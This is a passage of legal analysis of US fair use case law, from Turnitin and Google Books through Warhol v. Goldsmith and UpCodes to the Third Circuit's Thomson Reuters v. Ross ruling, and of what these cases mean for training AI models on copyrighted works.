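Turnitin, a plagiarism detection service, gave the public even less. Schools required students to submit their essays through it. The software made a digital fingerprint of each essay, compared it with websites, journals and earlier submissions, and showed the teacher what percentage appeared unoriginal. If the school chose, Turnitin also kept the essay for future comparisons. About 7,000 institutions subscribed and submitted some 125,000 papers a day. Four high school students sued Turnitin's owner, iParadigms, over the archive.

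The students argued that storing an essay whole and unaltered could not transform it. Judge William Traxler (2009) of the Fourth Circuit called this "clearly misguided", because a use can be transformative in function or purpose without changing the work. It did not matter that paraphrasing could fool the software, since a use need not achieve its purpose perfectly. The facts were unusually favourable to iParadigms, because no employee read the archived papers and the company had sent the four students' essays only to their own instructors. The students also claimed that Turnitin might send complete papers to other clients on request. They had no evidence that this had happened to theirs, so the court confined its ruling to archiving.

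### How Google Books limited what readers could see

In 2004 Google began scanning books from major research libraries. By 2015 it had scanned and indexed more than 20 million, most of them non-fiction and out of print. Anyone could search the collection for free. Google also let each library download copies of the books that library had supplied.

The libraries pooled their copies in a body called HathiTrust, whose search tool showed patrons which books contained a given word but displayed none of the text. Authors sued, and in 2014 the Second Circuit called the full-text database "a quintessentially transformative use". The court also upheld giving complete digital copies to people whose disabilities prevent them from reading print, but it did not call that use transformative, because those readers received the books for the ordinary purpose of reading them.

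Google's own service also displayed parts of the text, and Google was a commercial company. Three authors sued, including Jim Bouton, who wrote *Ball Four*. The parties negotiated a settlement under which Google would have paid rightsholders and made much wider use of the scans, but a judge rejected it in 2011 as unfair to absent authors. Google then won on summary judgment, and the Second Circuit affirmed in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). Pierre Leval, who had proposed the transformative use test 25 years earlier, wrote the opinion.

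Leval easily concluded that the search function was transformative. Google copied the books to provide information about them, such as which ones use a term and how often. Its "ngrams" tool also charted how the frequency of a phrase had changed over the centuries. Google had to copy every page, because searchers could not rely on an index of half a book to find out whether a word appears in it. Some critics had said that courts were straying from Leval's original idea by excusing copies that changed nothing. The Association of Research Libraries thinks his opinion fully answers that criticism.

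The snippets required more analysis, because they let people read the authors' sentences. They had a purpose connected with search. Someone looking for books on Einstein's theories may find one that mentions Einstein 39 times, and a snippet can reveal that Einstein is the author's cat. But Leval held that factor three should turn less on how much Google copied than on how much it made accessible to a public that might read it in place of the book. That made the design of the service central to the case. Google had set these limits:

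| Feature | Limit |
|---|---|
| Size of a snippet | An eighth of a page, or three lines on a 24-line page |
| Snippets for each search term | Three per book, and no more than one per page |
| Repeated searches | The same three snippets, from any computer |
| Permanently blocked text | One snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, about 22% of the book |
| Books without snippets | Dictionaries, cookbooks, books of short poems, and any book whose rightsholder asked |

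The plaintiffs' lawyers paid researchers to run searches on their clients' books over several weeks. The researchers never recovered as much as 16% of a book, and most of what they found was scattered fragments. Blocking 22% of the text still left 78% theoretically available, so the other restrictions must have kept most of that text out of reach. Leval thought even the 16% overstated the danger, because text retrieved out of order has little value as a substitute for the book. A coherent block of 16% would have raised "a very different question". Few people would try to read a book this way, since buying one costs little compared with weeks of labour.

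Leval accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets, but the law requires a meaningful or significant effect on the market. Many of the lost sales would also involve material that copyright does not protect, such as facts. For example, a student who searches for "Roosevelt polio" learns from a snippet that Franklin Roosevelt fell ill in 1921 and may no longer need the biography.

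The authors pointed out that publishers already licensed online previews of their books. Leval answered that those licences let people read substantial portions, while Google supplied only limited information about the contents. He distinguished snippets from telephone ringtones, which are also short. People buy a ringtone to hear the best part of the song, but a snippet is an arbitrarily divided piece of a page that contains the word the reader searched for.

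The authors also argued that hackers could steal and release the scans, and Leval agreed that unreasonable exposure to that risk might defeat a fair use claim. Google showed that it kept the scans on computers isolated from the public internet and protected them as it did its own confidential data. The authors' security expert had praised the system, and the authors could not identify any thefts.

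The libraries' copies were harder to control. The libraries had downloaded at least 2.7 million of them, under contracts that required them to obey copyright law and guard against leaks. Leval called the risk of misuse speculative. In asking the Supreme Court to hear the case, the Authors Guild argued that Google gave the libraries digital copies in exchange for access to printed books. It cited rulings from another circuit that a commercial copier cannot rely on its customers' fair use defence. The argument about the exchange has some force, because a library that received a scan got a complete book and not just information about one. The Supreme Court declined the case in 2016.

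Leval repeatedly restricted the ruling to snippet view as Google then operated it. If Google had shown whole pages, its case for fair use would have been much weaker, even though the scans on its servers would have been the same. Output limits therefore help a company in Google's position to excuse its earlier copying, as well as to avoid claims over particular passages. The company has to keep the limits in place, because loosening them could reopen the question of fair use. It also needs evidence that they work, which in this case came from the plaintiffs' failed attempt to get around them.

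### A search service that delivered too much

Fox News sued TVEyes, which recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made the broadcasts searchable, mainly through their closed captions. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, clients paid $500 a month. They could find every mention of a person or product, watch clips of up to ten minutes, and download, keep and share them.

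Fox challenged the video clips on appeal but did not challenge the searchable caption database. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Video News Aggregator Loses Fair Use Defense*, suggests that the *HathiTrust* and *Google Books* rulings may have discouraged it from doing so. Judge Dennis Jacobs (2018), in *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.*, found the clips at least somewhat transformative because they let clients pick out what they needed from a large volume of programming. TVEyes still lost, even though during the lawsuit it had stopped clients from playing clips one after another. Most news items run for less than ten minutes, so the service gave clients virtually all the Fox content they wanted, and it deprived Fox of revenue from offering or licensing a similar service.

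The law firm Proskauer thought the TVEyes ruling seemed to depart from recent trends, because the court put market effect ahead of transformative use. A commentary on infojustice, a website about intellectual property, dismissed it as an outlier. Yet the result follows naturally from *Google Books*, in which Leval had warned that a transformative purpose would not excuse revealing enough of a work to compete with it. Like Google, TVEyes copied everything and helped people search, but it showed them the whole story rather than three lines at a time.

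### Non-expressive use and generative models

Matthew Sag, the law professor who wrote *Predicting Fair Use*, explains these cases with a theory of what he calls non-expressive use. On this theory, copyright protects authors against people who communicate their expression to the public. A copy that only a machine processes communicates nothing, so it cannot replace the original for any reader. In October 2026, Sag applied the theory to the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supported neither party. He argues that such copying is fair use unless it causes some other significant market harm. He also argues that the trial judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* were following two decades of precedent when they called training on books highly transformative.

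Developers make a similar argument about training. They say that as long as the finished model does not reproduce the books it was trained on, the public receives only patterns of language, not the authors' expression. On this view, a language model is a more elaborate version of the ngrams tool.

Copyright owners reply that the search and detection tools directed people to works or reported facts about them, while a generative model produces new writing and pictures that can compete with the originals. The Copyright Alliance, in a brief supporting the owners in the OpenAI case, argues that the rulings on earlier technology are all distinguishable and do not dictate the result. Leval's reasoning supports much of this reply. He justified Google's copying by the information it supplied about the books, and someone who has a chatbot write a detective story learns nothing from it about the detective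 stories in the training data.

The reply is weaker against *Sega* and *Connectix*, where the copiers sold competing products and won. Owners have some good grounds for distinguishing those cases, though. Both involved software, whose functional parts nobody could examine without copying, so the courts gave it less protection than literature. The trial judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* refused in 2025 to extend the software cases to legal text. A developer can answer that nobody can examine statistical patterns across millions of books without copying either. But in *Sega*, Reinhardt also noted that Accolade had not tried to avoid "a customarily charged fee", and a developer may find that harder to show if other companies are paying for licences to train.

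The non-expressive theory also depends on what a model produces. Sag would judge whether a use is transformative by its outputs under realistic conditions. An output filter works for a chatbot roughly as the snippet limits did for Google Books, and it should strengthen the defence in the same way. But it does not stop a chatbot from writing an original detective story that takes a reader away from a human author. Reinhardt's opinion suggests that such competition is not the kind of harm copyright prevents, but he was considering a handful of video games, which a customer might buy alongside Sega's.

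## The Warhol decision and appeals court rulings since 2023

In *Warhol*, decided in May 2023, the Supreme Court reinterpreted a sentence in *Campbell* that many lower courts had relied on to find copying transformative. Those courts had often found it enough that a copy had a new message or look. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that a new message or look is not enough when the copier uses the work commercially for substantially the same purpose as the original. Appeals courts have since applied the decision to a pet photograph, a Netflix series, digitised library books and building standards. Copyright owners have won some of these cases and lost others.

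### Three payments for pictures of Prince

The dispute in the Supreme Court's *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023) began with a black and white portrait of the musician Prince, which Lynn Goldsmith took in her New York studio in 1981. Three years later Vanity Fair paid her $400 to let an artist use it as the reference for an illustration in a single issue. Andy Warhol made the illustration, a purple silkscreen portrait, and the magazine printed it with a credit to Goldsmith for the source photograph. Warhol also made 15 other works from the photograph without her knowledge.

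After Prince died in 2016, Vanity Fair's parent company, Condé Nast, put one of those works, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a commemorative magazine. The company paid $10,000 to the Andy Warhol Foundation, which claims the copyright in the series. Goldsmith received neither money nor credit. People magazine paid her $1,000 to use one of her photographs in its own tribute.

Goldsmith told the foundation that it had infringed her copyright. The foundation sued for a ruling that it had not, and she counterclaimed. The trial judge found fair use because Warhol had changed the portrayal of Prince from a vulnerable, uncomfortable person to an icon. The Second Circuit reversed, holding that all four fair use factors favoured Goldsmith.

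In the Supreme Court, the foundation challenged only the ruling on factor one. By then Goldsmith had dropped every claim except those about the 2016 licence and similar future licensing. The justices therefore ruled only on how factor one applied to the 2016 licence, and expressed no opinion on whether Warhol could lawfully make, show or sell the original works.

### Why a new meaning was not enough

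Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, was willing to assume that the silkscreen portrayed Prince as iconic and the photograph did not. But both were portraits of Prince that magazines used to illustrate stories about him, and the foundation had sold its licence. She concluded that when a copy and its original have the same or highly similar purposes and the use is commercial, factor one will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other justification.

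Her main reason was the owner's right to prepare derivative works. By statute, that right covers transforming a work, and most adaptations add meaning. A film of Alice Walker's *The Color Purple* contributes performances, images and music, and may change how people understand the novel, but the film-maker still needs a licence. If any new meaning made a use transformative, the fair use defence would override the owner's right to control adaptations. Sotomayor therefore required more transformation than a derivative work involves.

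*Campbell* had described a transformative use as one that alters the original with "new expression, meaning, or message". Sotomayor pointed out that 2 Live Crew's song had a new message and a new sound, yet the Court still asked whether it was a parody. On her reading, a new message is evidence of a different purpose but does not establish one.

Sotomayor's opinion gives judges three tools for factor one. First, they must examine the particular use that the owner challenges, because the same copy may be fair in one setting and unfair in another. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority and also wrote separately, thought the foundation might well have a defence if it displayed the Prince portrait in a nonprofit museum or printed it in a book about twentieth-century art. Sotomayor gave an example in which a change of use would weaken the defence. Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans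 comment on consumerism, whereas the label's purpose is to sell soup. If the foundation licensed one of the paintings to a soup company as its logo, the purposes would be much the same.

This use-by-use analysis suits generative AI, where one developer may copy a book for several reasons. But it does not make every new product a new use of the book. The 2016 licence was a new use of Goldsmith's photograph because *Orange Prince* visibly reproduced it. Launching a chatbot is a new use of a novel only if the model's weights or outputs contain protected parts of the novel. Otherwise the novelist can challenge only the copies the developer made to acquire and train on the novel.

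Second, judges must describe the purpose of that use with some precision. The Second Circuit had noted that both works were portraits of the same person. Sotomayor added that both appeared in magazines about Prince. The foundation wanted a still more specific description, in which Warhol's portrait showed Prince in a different light and commented on the dehumanising nature of celebrity. Sotomayor replied that this difference was too small to justify a commercial use in that setting, because otherwise anyone could make modest changes to a photograph, sell it to a magazine and call the result transformative.

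Third, the copier needs a justification. In the broad sense, a distinct purpose is enough, because it serves copyright's goal of promoting science and the arts without weakening the incentive to create. In the narrower sense, copying is justified when it is reasonably necessary to achieve the new purpose, as when a parodist imitates a song to mock it. The narrower justification matters most when the original and the copy serve similar purposes, or when a widely distributed copy could replace the original.

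A copier can sometimes meet the narrower test without commenting on the original. Sotomayor cited *Google v. Oracle*, where Google copied interface code so that programmers could keep using skills they already had. But she wrote that Goldsmith's photograph being helpful to Warhol was not enough, and that the foundation needed some reason other than "I can make it better".

### Justice Kagan's dissent

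Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, thought the majority had abandoned the Court's own test. The test from *Campbell* was whether the new work altered the old one with new expression, meaning or message. The Court had repeated it two years earlier in *Google v. Oracle*, using a Warhol painting as its example of a transformative work. Sotomayor answered that the example referred to the soup cans, which comment on the logo they copy.

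Kagan asked readers to imagine a magazine editor choosing between Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's portrait. She argued that the editor would not choose at random, because the pictures look different and convey different things. In her view, that difference should have counted in Warhol's favour under factor one, though he might still have lost on the other factors. She also argued that artists have always built on earlier work, and that copyright defeats its own purpose when it stops them.

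The majority answered the editor example well, pointing out that an editor might also prefer an unauthorised sequel to the short story it continues, but that this preference would not make the sequel fair use. People, Time and Rolling Stone had all chosen different portraits for their Prince tributes, and all of those portraits served the same purpose.

Kagan's objection about films is harder to answer. She observed that a film-maker who adapts a novel sells a different product to different buyers in a different market. If factor one depends on whether two works serve the same commercial purpose, it should favour the film-maker, leaving only factor four to protect the novelist. Sotomayor denied that her test had this result, citing her discussion of degrees of difference, commerciality and justification. But whether a film shares a novel's purpose depends on whether the judge describes that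 purpose as telling the story or as providing something to read. The majority opinion tells judges to consider the original's typical use and what the copier objectively does with it, but gives no rule for choosing between two accurate descriptions of purpose.

### When a copier needs a separate justification

Two appeals courts have since had to interpret the justification requirement. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Romanova v. Amilus Inc* summarises the simpler case. Jana Romanova photographed a woman at home with two snakes and licensed the picture to National Geographic. Amilus, a company with a subscription website, used it without permission in an article about pet trends.

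Amilus never responded to the lawsuit. The trial judge raised fair use on her own initiative and dismissed the claim. In May 2025 the Second Circuit reversed in an opinion by Leval and ordered a default judgment for Romanova. According to *Copyright's Big Year* (2026), a review of recent rulings by the law firm Debevoise, the court found nothing in the record to support fair use and emphasised that a defendant needs a suitable justification for copying. Amilus had used the photograph to illustrate an article about pets, roughly the same use National Geographic had paid for. infojustice welcomed the opinion as a needed clarification of "justification" after *Warhol*. But the facts were so one-sided that Romanova would probably have won under the old test too.

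The Tenth Circuit changed its mind in a closer case. Timothy Sepi once worked at the Oklahoma zoo of Joe Exotic, the subject of the Netflix series *Tiger King*. After leaving, he set a camera on a tripod and recorded the funeral of Exotic's husband, Travis Maldonado. The series used 66 seconds of the 24-minute video to show Exotic giving a eulogy while Maldonado's mother complained that he was acting.

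A trial judge found fair use in 2022, but a panel of three appeals judges reversed in March 2024, after *Warhol*. The law firm Finnegan explains that the panel found the series failed factor one because it did not comment on Sepi's video itself. That reasoning would have weakened the fair use defense of any documentary maker who borrowed footage to comment on a person or an event rather than on the footage. Two months later the Tenth Circuit (2024) vacated its judgment and asked for further argument, including on how the opinion would affect documentary makers.

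The same three Tenth Circuit judges ruled for Netflix in *Whyte Monkee Productions, LLC v. Netflix, Inc.* on April 30, 2026. Chief Judge Jerome Holmes treated the two kinds of justification as alternatives. If the copier's purpose is different enough, the use is justified in the broad sense, and the copier probably needs no further reason. If the purposes are close, the copier will probably have to show that the copying was reasonably necessary. The court then weighs the degree of transformation against the commercial character of the use.

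The purpose of Sepi's video, clear from the video itself, was to commemorate Maldonado. Netflix used the excerpt to illustrate Exotic's supposed megalomania and to comment on people who breed big cats. Holmes considered these purposes different enough that Netflix did not have to target the video. He also measured commerciality by what Netflix gained from the excerpt, which made up 0.35% of the series, rather than from the whole series. The court found that the other three factors also favoured Netflix. According to Ball and Cox-Parra's *Tenth Circuit Roars*, the video was largely factual and already public, the excerpt was short, and Sepi had shown no market harm.

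Holmes's approach would help an AI developer that persuades a judge that training has a very different purpose from reading, because the developer would not then have to prove that it needed any particular novel. It could also argue that one novel among millions adds almost nothing to its revenue. But Netflix copied about 5% of one video, and Holmes relied on how little it took. He contrasted *Tiger King* with an older documentary about Elvis Presley whose makers let some television clips run at length. Those clips entertained viewers in the same way as the original broadcasts, and the Ninth Circuit upheld an order against the film. A developer that copies entire books can't argue that it took little, and would have to justify the amount by its purpose, as Google did with its book scans.

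The Second Circuit also ruled for a broadcaster in September 2025. The television host Jimmy Kimmel had used invented names to request absurd videos from former congressman George Santos, then showed the videos in a segment called "Will Santos Say It?". Santos argued that the use was not transformative and that Kimmel had obtained the videos in bad faith. The court affirmed the dismissal of his copyright claims in a very short opinion, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Santos v. Kimmel*.

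### Free books and free building standards

Two later cases involved defendants who put complete, unaltered works online for free. The Internet Archive lost in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), while UpCodes, a startup, won at a preliminary stage in 2026. The outcomes differed mainly because the judges described the defendants' purposes differently.

ASTM is a nonprofit that writes technical standards for industry and gets about 70% of its revenue from selling them. Lawmakers often require builders to follow these standards without reproducing the text in the law. Philadelphia, for example, adopted the 2018 International Building Code, which refers to ASTM's standards for steel and aluminium. UpCodes, which runs a searchable library of building codes, posted ten of the standards in full. Anyone who opened a free account could read them, and UpCodes charged for extra tools such as annotation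 and AI features. ASTM sued and asked for a preliminary injunction.

On April 7, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the trial judge's refusal. In *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.*, Judge L. Felipe Restrepo (2026) wrote that ASTM publishes its standards to spread current best practice, whereas UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law is. He adopted this distinction from the D.C. Circuit, which had ruled in 2023 for a nonprofit that posted 184 standards with legal force.

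Restrepo based the distinction on what UpCodes did with the documents. UpCodes posted only standards that had become part of the law, arranged them by jurisdiction and included local amendments. When ASTM revised a standard, UpCodes kept showing the old version if that was the one in force, as it was for nine of the ten standards. Its use was also justified in the narrower sense, because publishing the law requires copying it.

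ASTM had relied on *Hachette*. The Internet Archive gave readers free digital copies of publishers' books and marketed itself as an alternative to buying print books or licensing e-books. As Restrepo recounts, the Second Circuit held that the copies served "the same exact purpose as the originals", which was to let people read them. The only relevant change was the medium. The court found the link between the copying and any profit too weak to call the use commercial, but the Internet Archive still lost. The judges also worried that free copies would leave authors with little motive to write, which would harm the public.

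The two rulings are harder to distinguish than Restrepo suggested. An engineer who opens a steel standard on UpCodes may want exactly what ASTM's customers want, such as the required thickness of a pipe wall. The Internet Archive could likewise have described its purpose as public access to knowledge. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* similarly argues that the court confused the company's stated mission with the actual purpose of its use. Restrepo had anticipated this objection, and the outdated standards are evidence that UpCodes was doing something ASTM was not. But he conceded that both parties served professionals who wanted to comply with building rules, and held that some overlap in audience or aim need not defeat fair use.

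The ruling on market effect was also tentative. The trial judge had found that UpCodes's copies were effective substitutes for ASTM's. Restrepo accepted that substitution is the kind of harm that counts, but he saw little sign of large harm. Sales of the individual standards had dropped after ASTM updated them, and nobody had shown how many subscribers cancelled because of UpCodes. He called factor four equivocal and relied on the other three. This was generous to UpCodes, which had the burden of proof, since a similar gap in the evidence had kept 2 Live Crew from winning outright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* lists the result as a preliminary finding, and better evidence on subscriptions could still change it.

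Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, reported that the decision might give AI developers a way to win, though it may be a difficult one. The decision helps developers because it held that a company can copy a whole work word for word, expecting commercial benefits, and still have a transformative purpose. But the case concerned technical standards, which are mostly factual, and these standards had become law. Novels don't have that legal status, and a developer can build a language model without any particular novel.

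### One act of training, described three ways

Suppose a developer copies a detective novel, trains a language model on it and sells access to the resulting chatbot. The chatbot answers questions, writes software and, when users ask, writes detective stories. The novelist sues over the training copies. Three lawyers could describe the same conduct accurately and reach different answers on factor one:

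| Purpose of the training | Does it match the novel's purpose of giving readers a story? | Likely effect on factor one |
|---|---|---|
| Learning language patterns | No. Nobody buys a detective novel for its word statistics | Favours the developer |
| Building a chatbot | Partly. Some users want stories, but many want emails or code | Uncertain, and depends on evidence of use |
| Supplying text that competes with novels | Yes | Favours the novelist, unless the developer has another justification |

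The first description resembles the one Leval accepted in *Google Books*, where the copying produced information about books. It also gives the developer a narrower justification, because software cannot learn patterns from text it has not copied. Under the third description, the developer's position is similar to the Warhol Foundation's. Its use would be commercial and would share the original's purpose, so the developer would need a compelling reason to copy. Improving a model's prose by training it on good novels would be a weak justification, because the foundation also found Goldsmith's picture useful.

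These descriptions differ in what they cover as well as in how general they are. The first covers what happens inside the computer, the second the product, and the third one of the product's effects on other people. A judge who chooses among them is deciding how far beyond the act of copying to look. *Warhol* gives some support for looking beyond the computer, since Sotomayor judged the silkscreen by its use on a magazine cover. But the owner in that case was challenging the magazine licence itself, while our novelist is challenging copies that no reader ever sees.

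The third description is also flawed, because the word "competes" makes a claim about market harm, which belongs under factor four. Sotomayor wrote that economic harm to the owner is not the question under factor one, though a use with a different purpose is less likely to cause it. "Supplying fiction to readers" would be fairer. It still matches the novel's purpose, but the novelist would have to show that this is really what the developer is doing. Gorsuch might accept the original wording, because he thought the important point in *Warhol* was that the foundation's use competed with Goldsmith's photograph.

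Since the purpose is an objective question, the developer's conduct should influence which description a judge accepts. Advertising a tool that writes novels, or training a separate version on one author's books to imitate her, would support the third description. Records showing that hardly anyone asks the chatbot for fiction would support the first or second. An output filter would help show that the developer isn't distributing the training books, but it wouldn't help show that the developer isn't supplying fiction.

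A developer that says it had to copy modern novels may have to explain why licensed or older books would not have been enough. It could answer with tests showing that a model trained without the disputed books performs much worse. The more modern novels it can license at a reasonable price, the harder it is to argue that unlicensed copying was reasonably necessary. But if the judge follows Holmes and finds the purpose different enough, the developer may not need to make that argument.

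### How much the law changed

*Warhol* can be read as sharply narrowing fair use. Kagan thought the majority had left the first-factor test "in shambles", and the law professor Ochoa (2023) expressed a similar worry in his title, *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use*. Before the decision, a defendant could expect a new message to count heavily under factor one. Now a defendant must show a different purpose and, if the purposes are close, a good reason for copying that work. The Tenth Circuit's first *Tiger King* ruling showed how far judges could take this narrower approach. Authors Alliance's *Tiger King 2* (2026) calls that ruling one of the more concerning of the few appeals decisions since *Warhol* and says the new opinion largely corrects it.

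On the other reading, the Court corrected an overused idea and left the technology cases intact. The majority opinion contains good evidence for this. Sotomayor quoted Leval's *Google Books* opinion with approval, and her examples of a distinct purpose included providing otherwise unavailable information about a work. She explained *Google v. Oracle* as consistent with her approach. She also found a transformative purpose in a case where a newspaper reprinted a beauty queen's photograph unaltered to explain a controversy over her title. So a use can still be transformative when the copier does not change the work.

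The later results fit this second reading better, though they are a weak test of it. The Internet Archive and Amilus would probably have lost before 2023. Netflix had won in the trial court under the older test, and the 2009 plagiarism-checker ruling had already excused unaltered copies that served a new function. Even Goldsmith had won in the Second Circuit in 2021, two years before the Supreme Court ruled for her. Among these appeals rulings, only the first *Tiger King* opinion seems to have depended on a strict reading of *Warhol*, and the judges withdrew it.

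The change is likely to matter most when a copier makes the same general kind of work as the original and relies on its new look or sound. A developer whose image generator turns photographs into magazine illustrations is close to that position. It could no longer rest its defence on the novelty of the pictures, and would have to argue that it copied the photographs for a different purpose. None of the defendants in the later appeals discussed here sold a tool that produces new works of the same kind as those it copied, so the judges did not have to choose among the three descriptions of training.

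## Thomson Reuters v. Ross, the first appeals court ruling on AI training

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to decide whether training an AI system on copyrighted material was fair use. It ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a competing search tool. The tool did not generate text and did the same job as Westlaw, so the case was easier for the copyright owner than a suit over a general chatbot would be. But the judges decided the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use, based on what the finished product was for, and courts can apply that test to any trained model.

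### From headnote to search result

Court opinions are free for anyone to copy. Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each opinion, and Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes. According to Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, the editors are told to generally follow the court's language, add enough context for each headnote to make sense by itself, and keep it to 800 characters where possible. Clicking on a headnote takes the reader to the passage it summarises.

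Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering a competition to apply IBM's Watson computer to an industry's problems. They wanted to let lawyers ask questions in plain language instead of constructing keyword searches. Their tool drew on about ten million opinions and answered each question with passages from them.

To train its AI, Ross needed thousands of legal questions matched with good and bad answers. It first tried to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Ross then turned to LegalEase Solutions, which produced about 25,000 memos with help from a subcontractor. Each memo asked a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

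The drafters based many of the questions on headnotes. For example, a hypothetical headnote might read, "A landlord who knows that a stair is broken must repair it within a reasonable time." A drafter could turn that into "Must a landlord who knows that a stair is broken repair it within a reasonable time?" and then look for passages. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had already linked to the headnote. Ross therefore got the wording of these questions from Westlaw's editors, and often the right answers too. The model learned from these pairs which passages respond well to which questions, but it never showed users the headnotes.

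The trial judge arrived at the figure of 2,243 infringed headnotes by comparing texts. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes for which the memo question closely resembled the headnote but differed significantly from the underlying opinion. The judge reviewed these and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of them. He also had to check the opinions, because a drafter who took the words from a judge had copied nothing that Thomson Reuters owned.

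### A trial judge reverses himself

The trial judge was Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge sitting temporarily in the Delaware district court. In September 2023 he largely denied both sides' requests for summary judgment. He left fair use to a jury because he thought it depended on a factual dispute over whether Ross's model had learned only language patterns from the headnotes or had learned to reproduce the editors' drafting.

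Bibas changed his mind before trial, remarking that "wisdom does not always find me". On February 11, 2025, he held that Ross had infringed the 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair. *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (Englund and Marino, 2025) reports that he decided factors one and four for Thomson Reuters and factors two and three for Ross. On factor three, he followed *Google Books* and considered how much of the work had reached the public, and none of the headnotes had.

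In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) argued that Bibas barely addressed the most important question, which was how Ross's copying differed from copying that earlier courts had excused. Those courts had excused a plagiarism checker and library search tools that kept their copies hidden from users, as Ross did. Sag wrote that Bibas came closest to distinguishing those cases when he observed that Ross, much like Westlaw, retrieved opinions in response to questions. The appeals court later developed this distinction more fully.

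Bibas allowed an immediate appeal on whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use was fair. By then Ross had been out of business for years. It had closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

### What the product was for

The three appeals judges included L. Felipe Restrepo, who had recently written the *UpCodes* opinion excusing a company that posted building standards in full. The court gave both sides two weeks to explain how that decision affected the appeal, according to a docket order in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). Ross relied heavily on *UpCodes* at the June hearing. But its lawyer conceded that "at some level" Ross and Westlaw were the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

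Ross argued that its use of the headnotes was new because it used them only to train software, while Westlaw shows them to lawyers. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reports that the court accepted this as "arguably" a slight difference but gave it little weight. Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a platform with the same ultimate purpose, so the court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

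The Third Circuit described the purpose of the training in terms of the product Ross was building. A narrower description, such as teaching software to recognise relevant passages, would have favoured Ross. The court's approach went a step beyond *Warhol*, where the product itself reproduced the photograph. Ross's search results reproduced no headnotes, so the court was attributing the finished product's purpose to copies that had stayed inside the company.

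The court distinguished *Google Books* because Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, whereas Ross was trying to replace Westlaw.

### Why convenience was not enough

Ross also relied on the software cases, from *Sega* to *Google v. Oracle*. *Sega* seems to support Ross in one respect, since Accolade also sold a competing product, but Accolade had to copy to reach what it needed. Ross's drafters could have written their questions from ten million free opinions. They used headnotes because these were, in a phrase from the trial record, "an easy way" to frame the questions. The court responded, as quoted by Brinsa, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

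This reasoning is convincing on the facts. Writing 25,000 questions from the opinions would have taken longer and cost more, but copying always saves time and money, so an excuse based on savings would cover almost everyone. Ross also lacked UpCodes's excuse that nobody can publish the law without copying it, because a headnote is one editor's summary and a lawyer can read the opinion without it.

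Ross had a better argument about what made the memos valuable. A model that matches questions with passages learns mainly from the matches. The exact wording of a question probably matters less, and copyright does not protect the fact that a passage supports a point of law. On this view, Ross mostly gained the editors' labour, which copyright does not protect either. But the memos' drafters had taken the wording along with the matches, and Ross no longer disputed that by the time of the appeal.

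Factor two leaned slightly towards Ross because the headnotes were published and largely factual.

### A small fraction of a large database

Ross pointed out that it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, which is roughly 22,000, or about ten times the 2,243 in the ruling. The court still counted factor three against Ross. According to Brinsa, the court reasoned that each headnote is a complete work, so Ross had copied thousands of whole works rather than a small part of one. Ross had also taken more than it needed, because the opinions were freely available and it had no transformative purpose.

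The appeals court departed from Bibas on factor three. He had considered how much of the headnotes reached the public, while his colleagues considered how much Ross needed to take. The change matters to AI developers because they can control what reaches the public. An output filter that hides every training text would have satisfied Bibas on this factor, but under the Third Circuit's approach it may do little for a developer whose purpose has already failed under factor one.

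Treating each headnote as a complete work would not necessarily multiply the statutory damages, because the Copyright Act counts all the parts of a compilation as one work when setting them. If a court treats Westlaw as a compilation, Ross could owe one award of at most $150,000 instead of 2,243 awards.

### Which market Ross harmed

The evidence of substitution was unusually direct. Ross advertised its platform against Westlaw at prices "in line with" Westlaw's, its executives hoped customers would treat it as a substitute, and some law firms switched. ASTM had no comparable evidence against UpCodes.

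These firms left Westlaw for Ross's rival search tool, which didn't show them any of Westlaw's headnotes. Some might have left even if Ross had written every question from scratch. A critic could fairly say that the harm came from competition, which the Ninth Circuit tolerated in *Sega*, rather than from copying. The Third Circuit's answer has to be that Ross used the copied material to build the rival tool and had no good reason to copy it. Factor four therefore depends heavily on the court's conclusions about purpose and necessity.

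Commentators disagree about whether the appeals court also relied on harm to a training-licence market, as Bibas had in 2025. Brinsa describes the court's finding only as substitution in Westlaw's own market. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports a much broader rule, that training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. Mills quotes the court as writing that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing". According to Mills, the court also noted that Thomson Reuters trains its own AI products on headnotes, and reasoned that a lack of licences to outsiders does not disprove the market.

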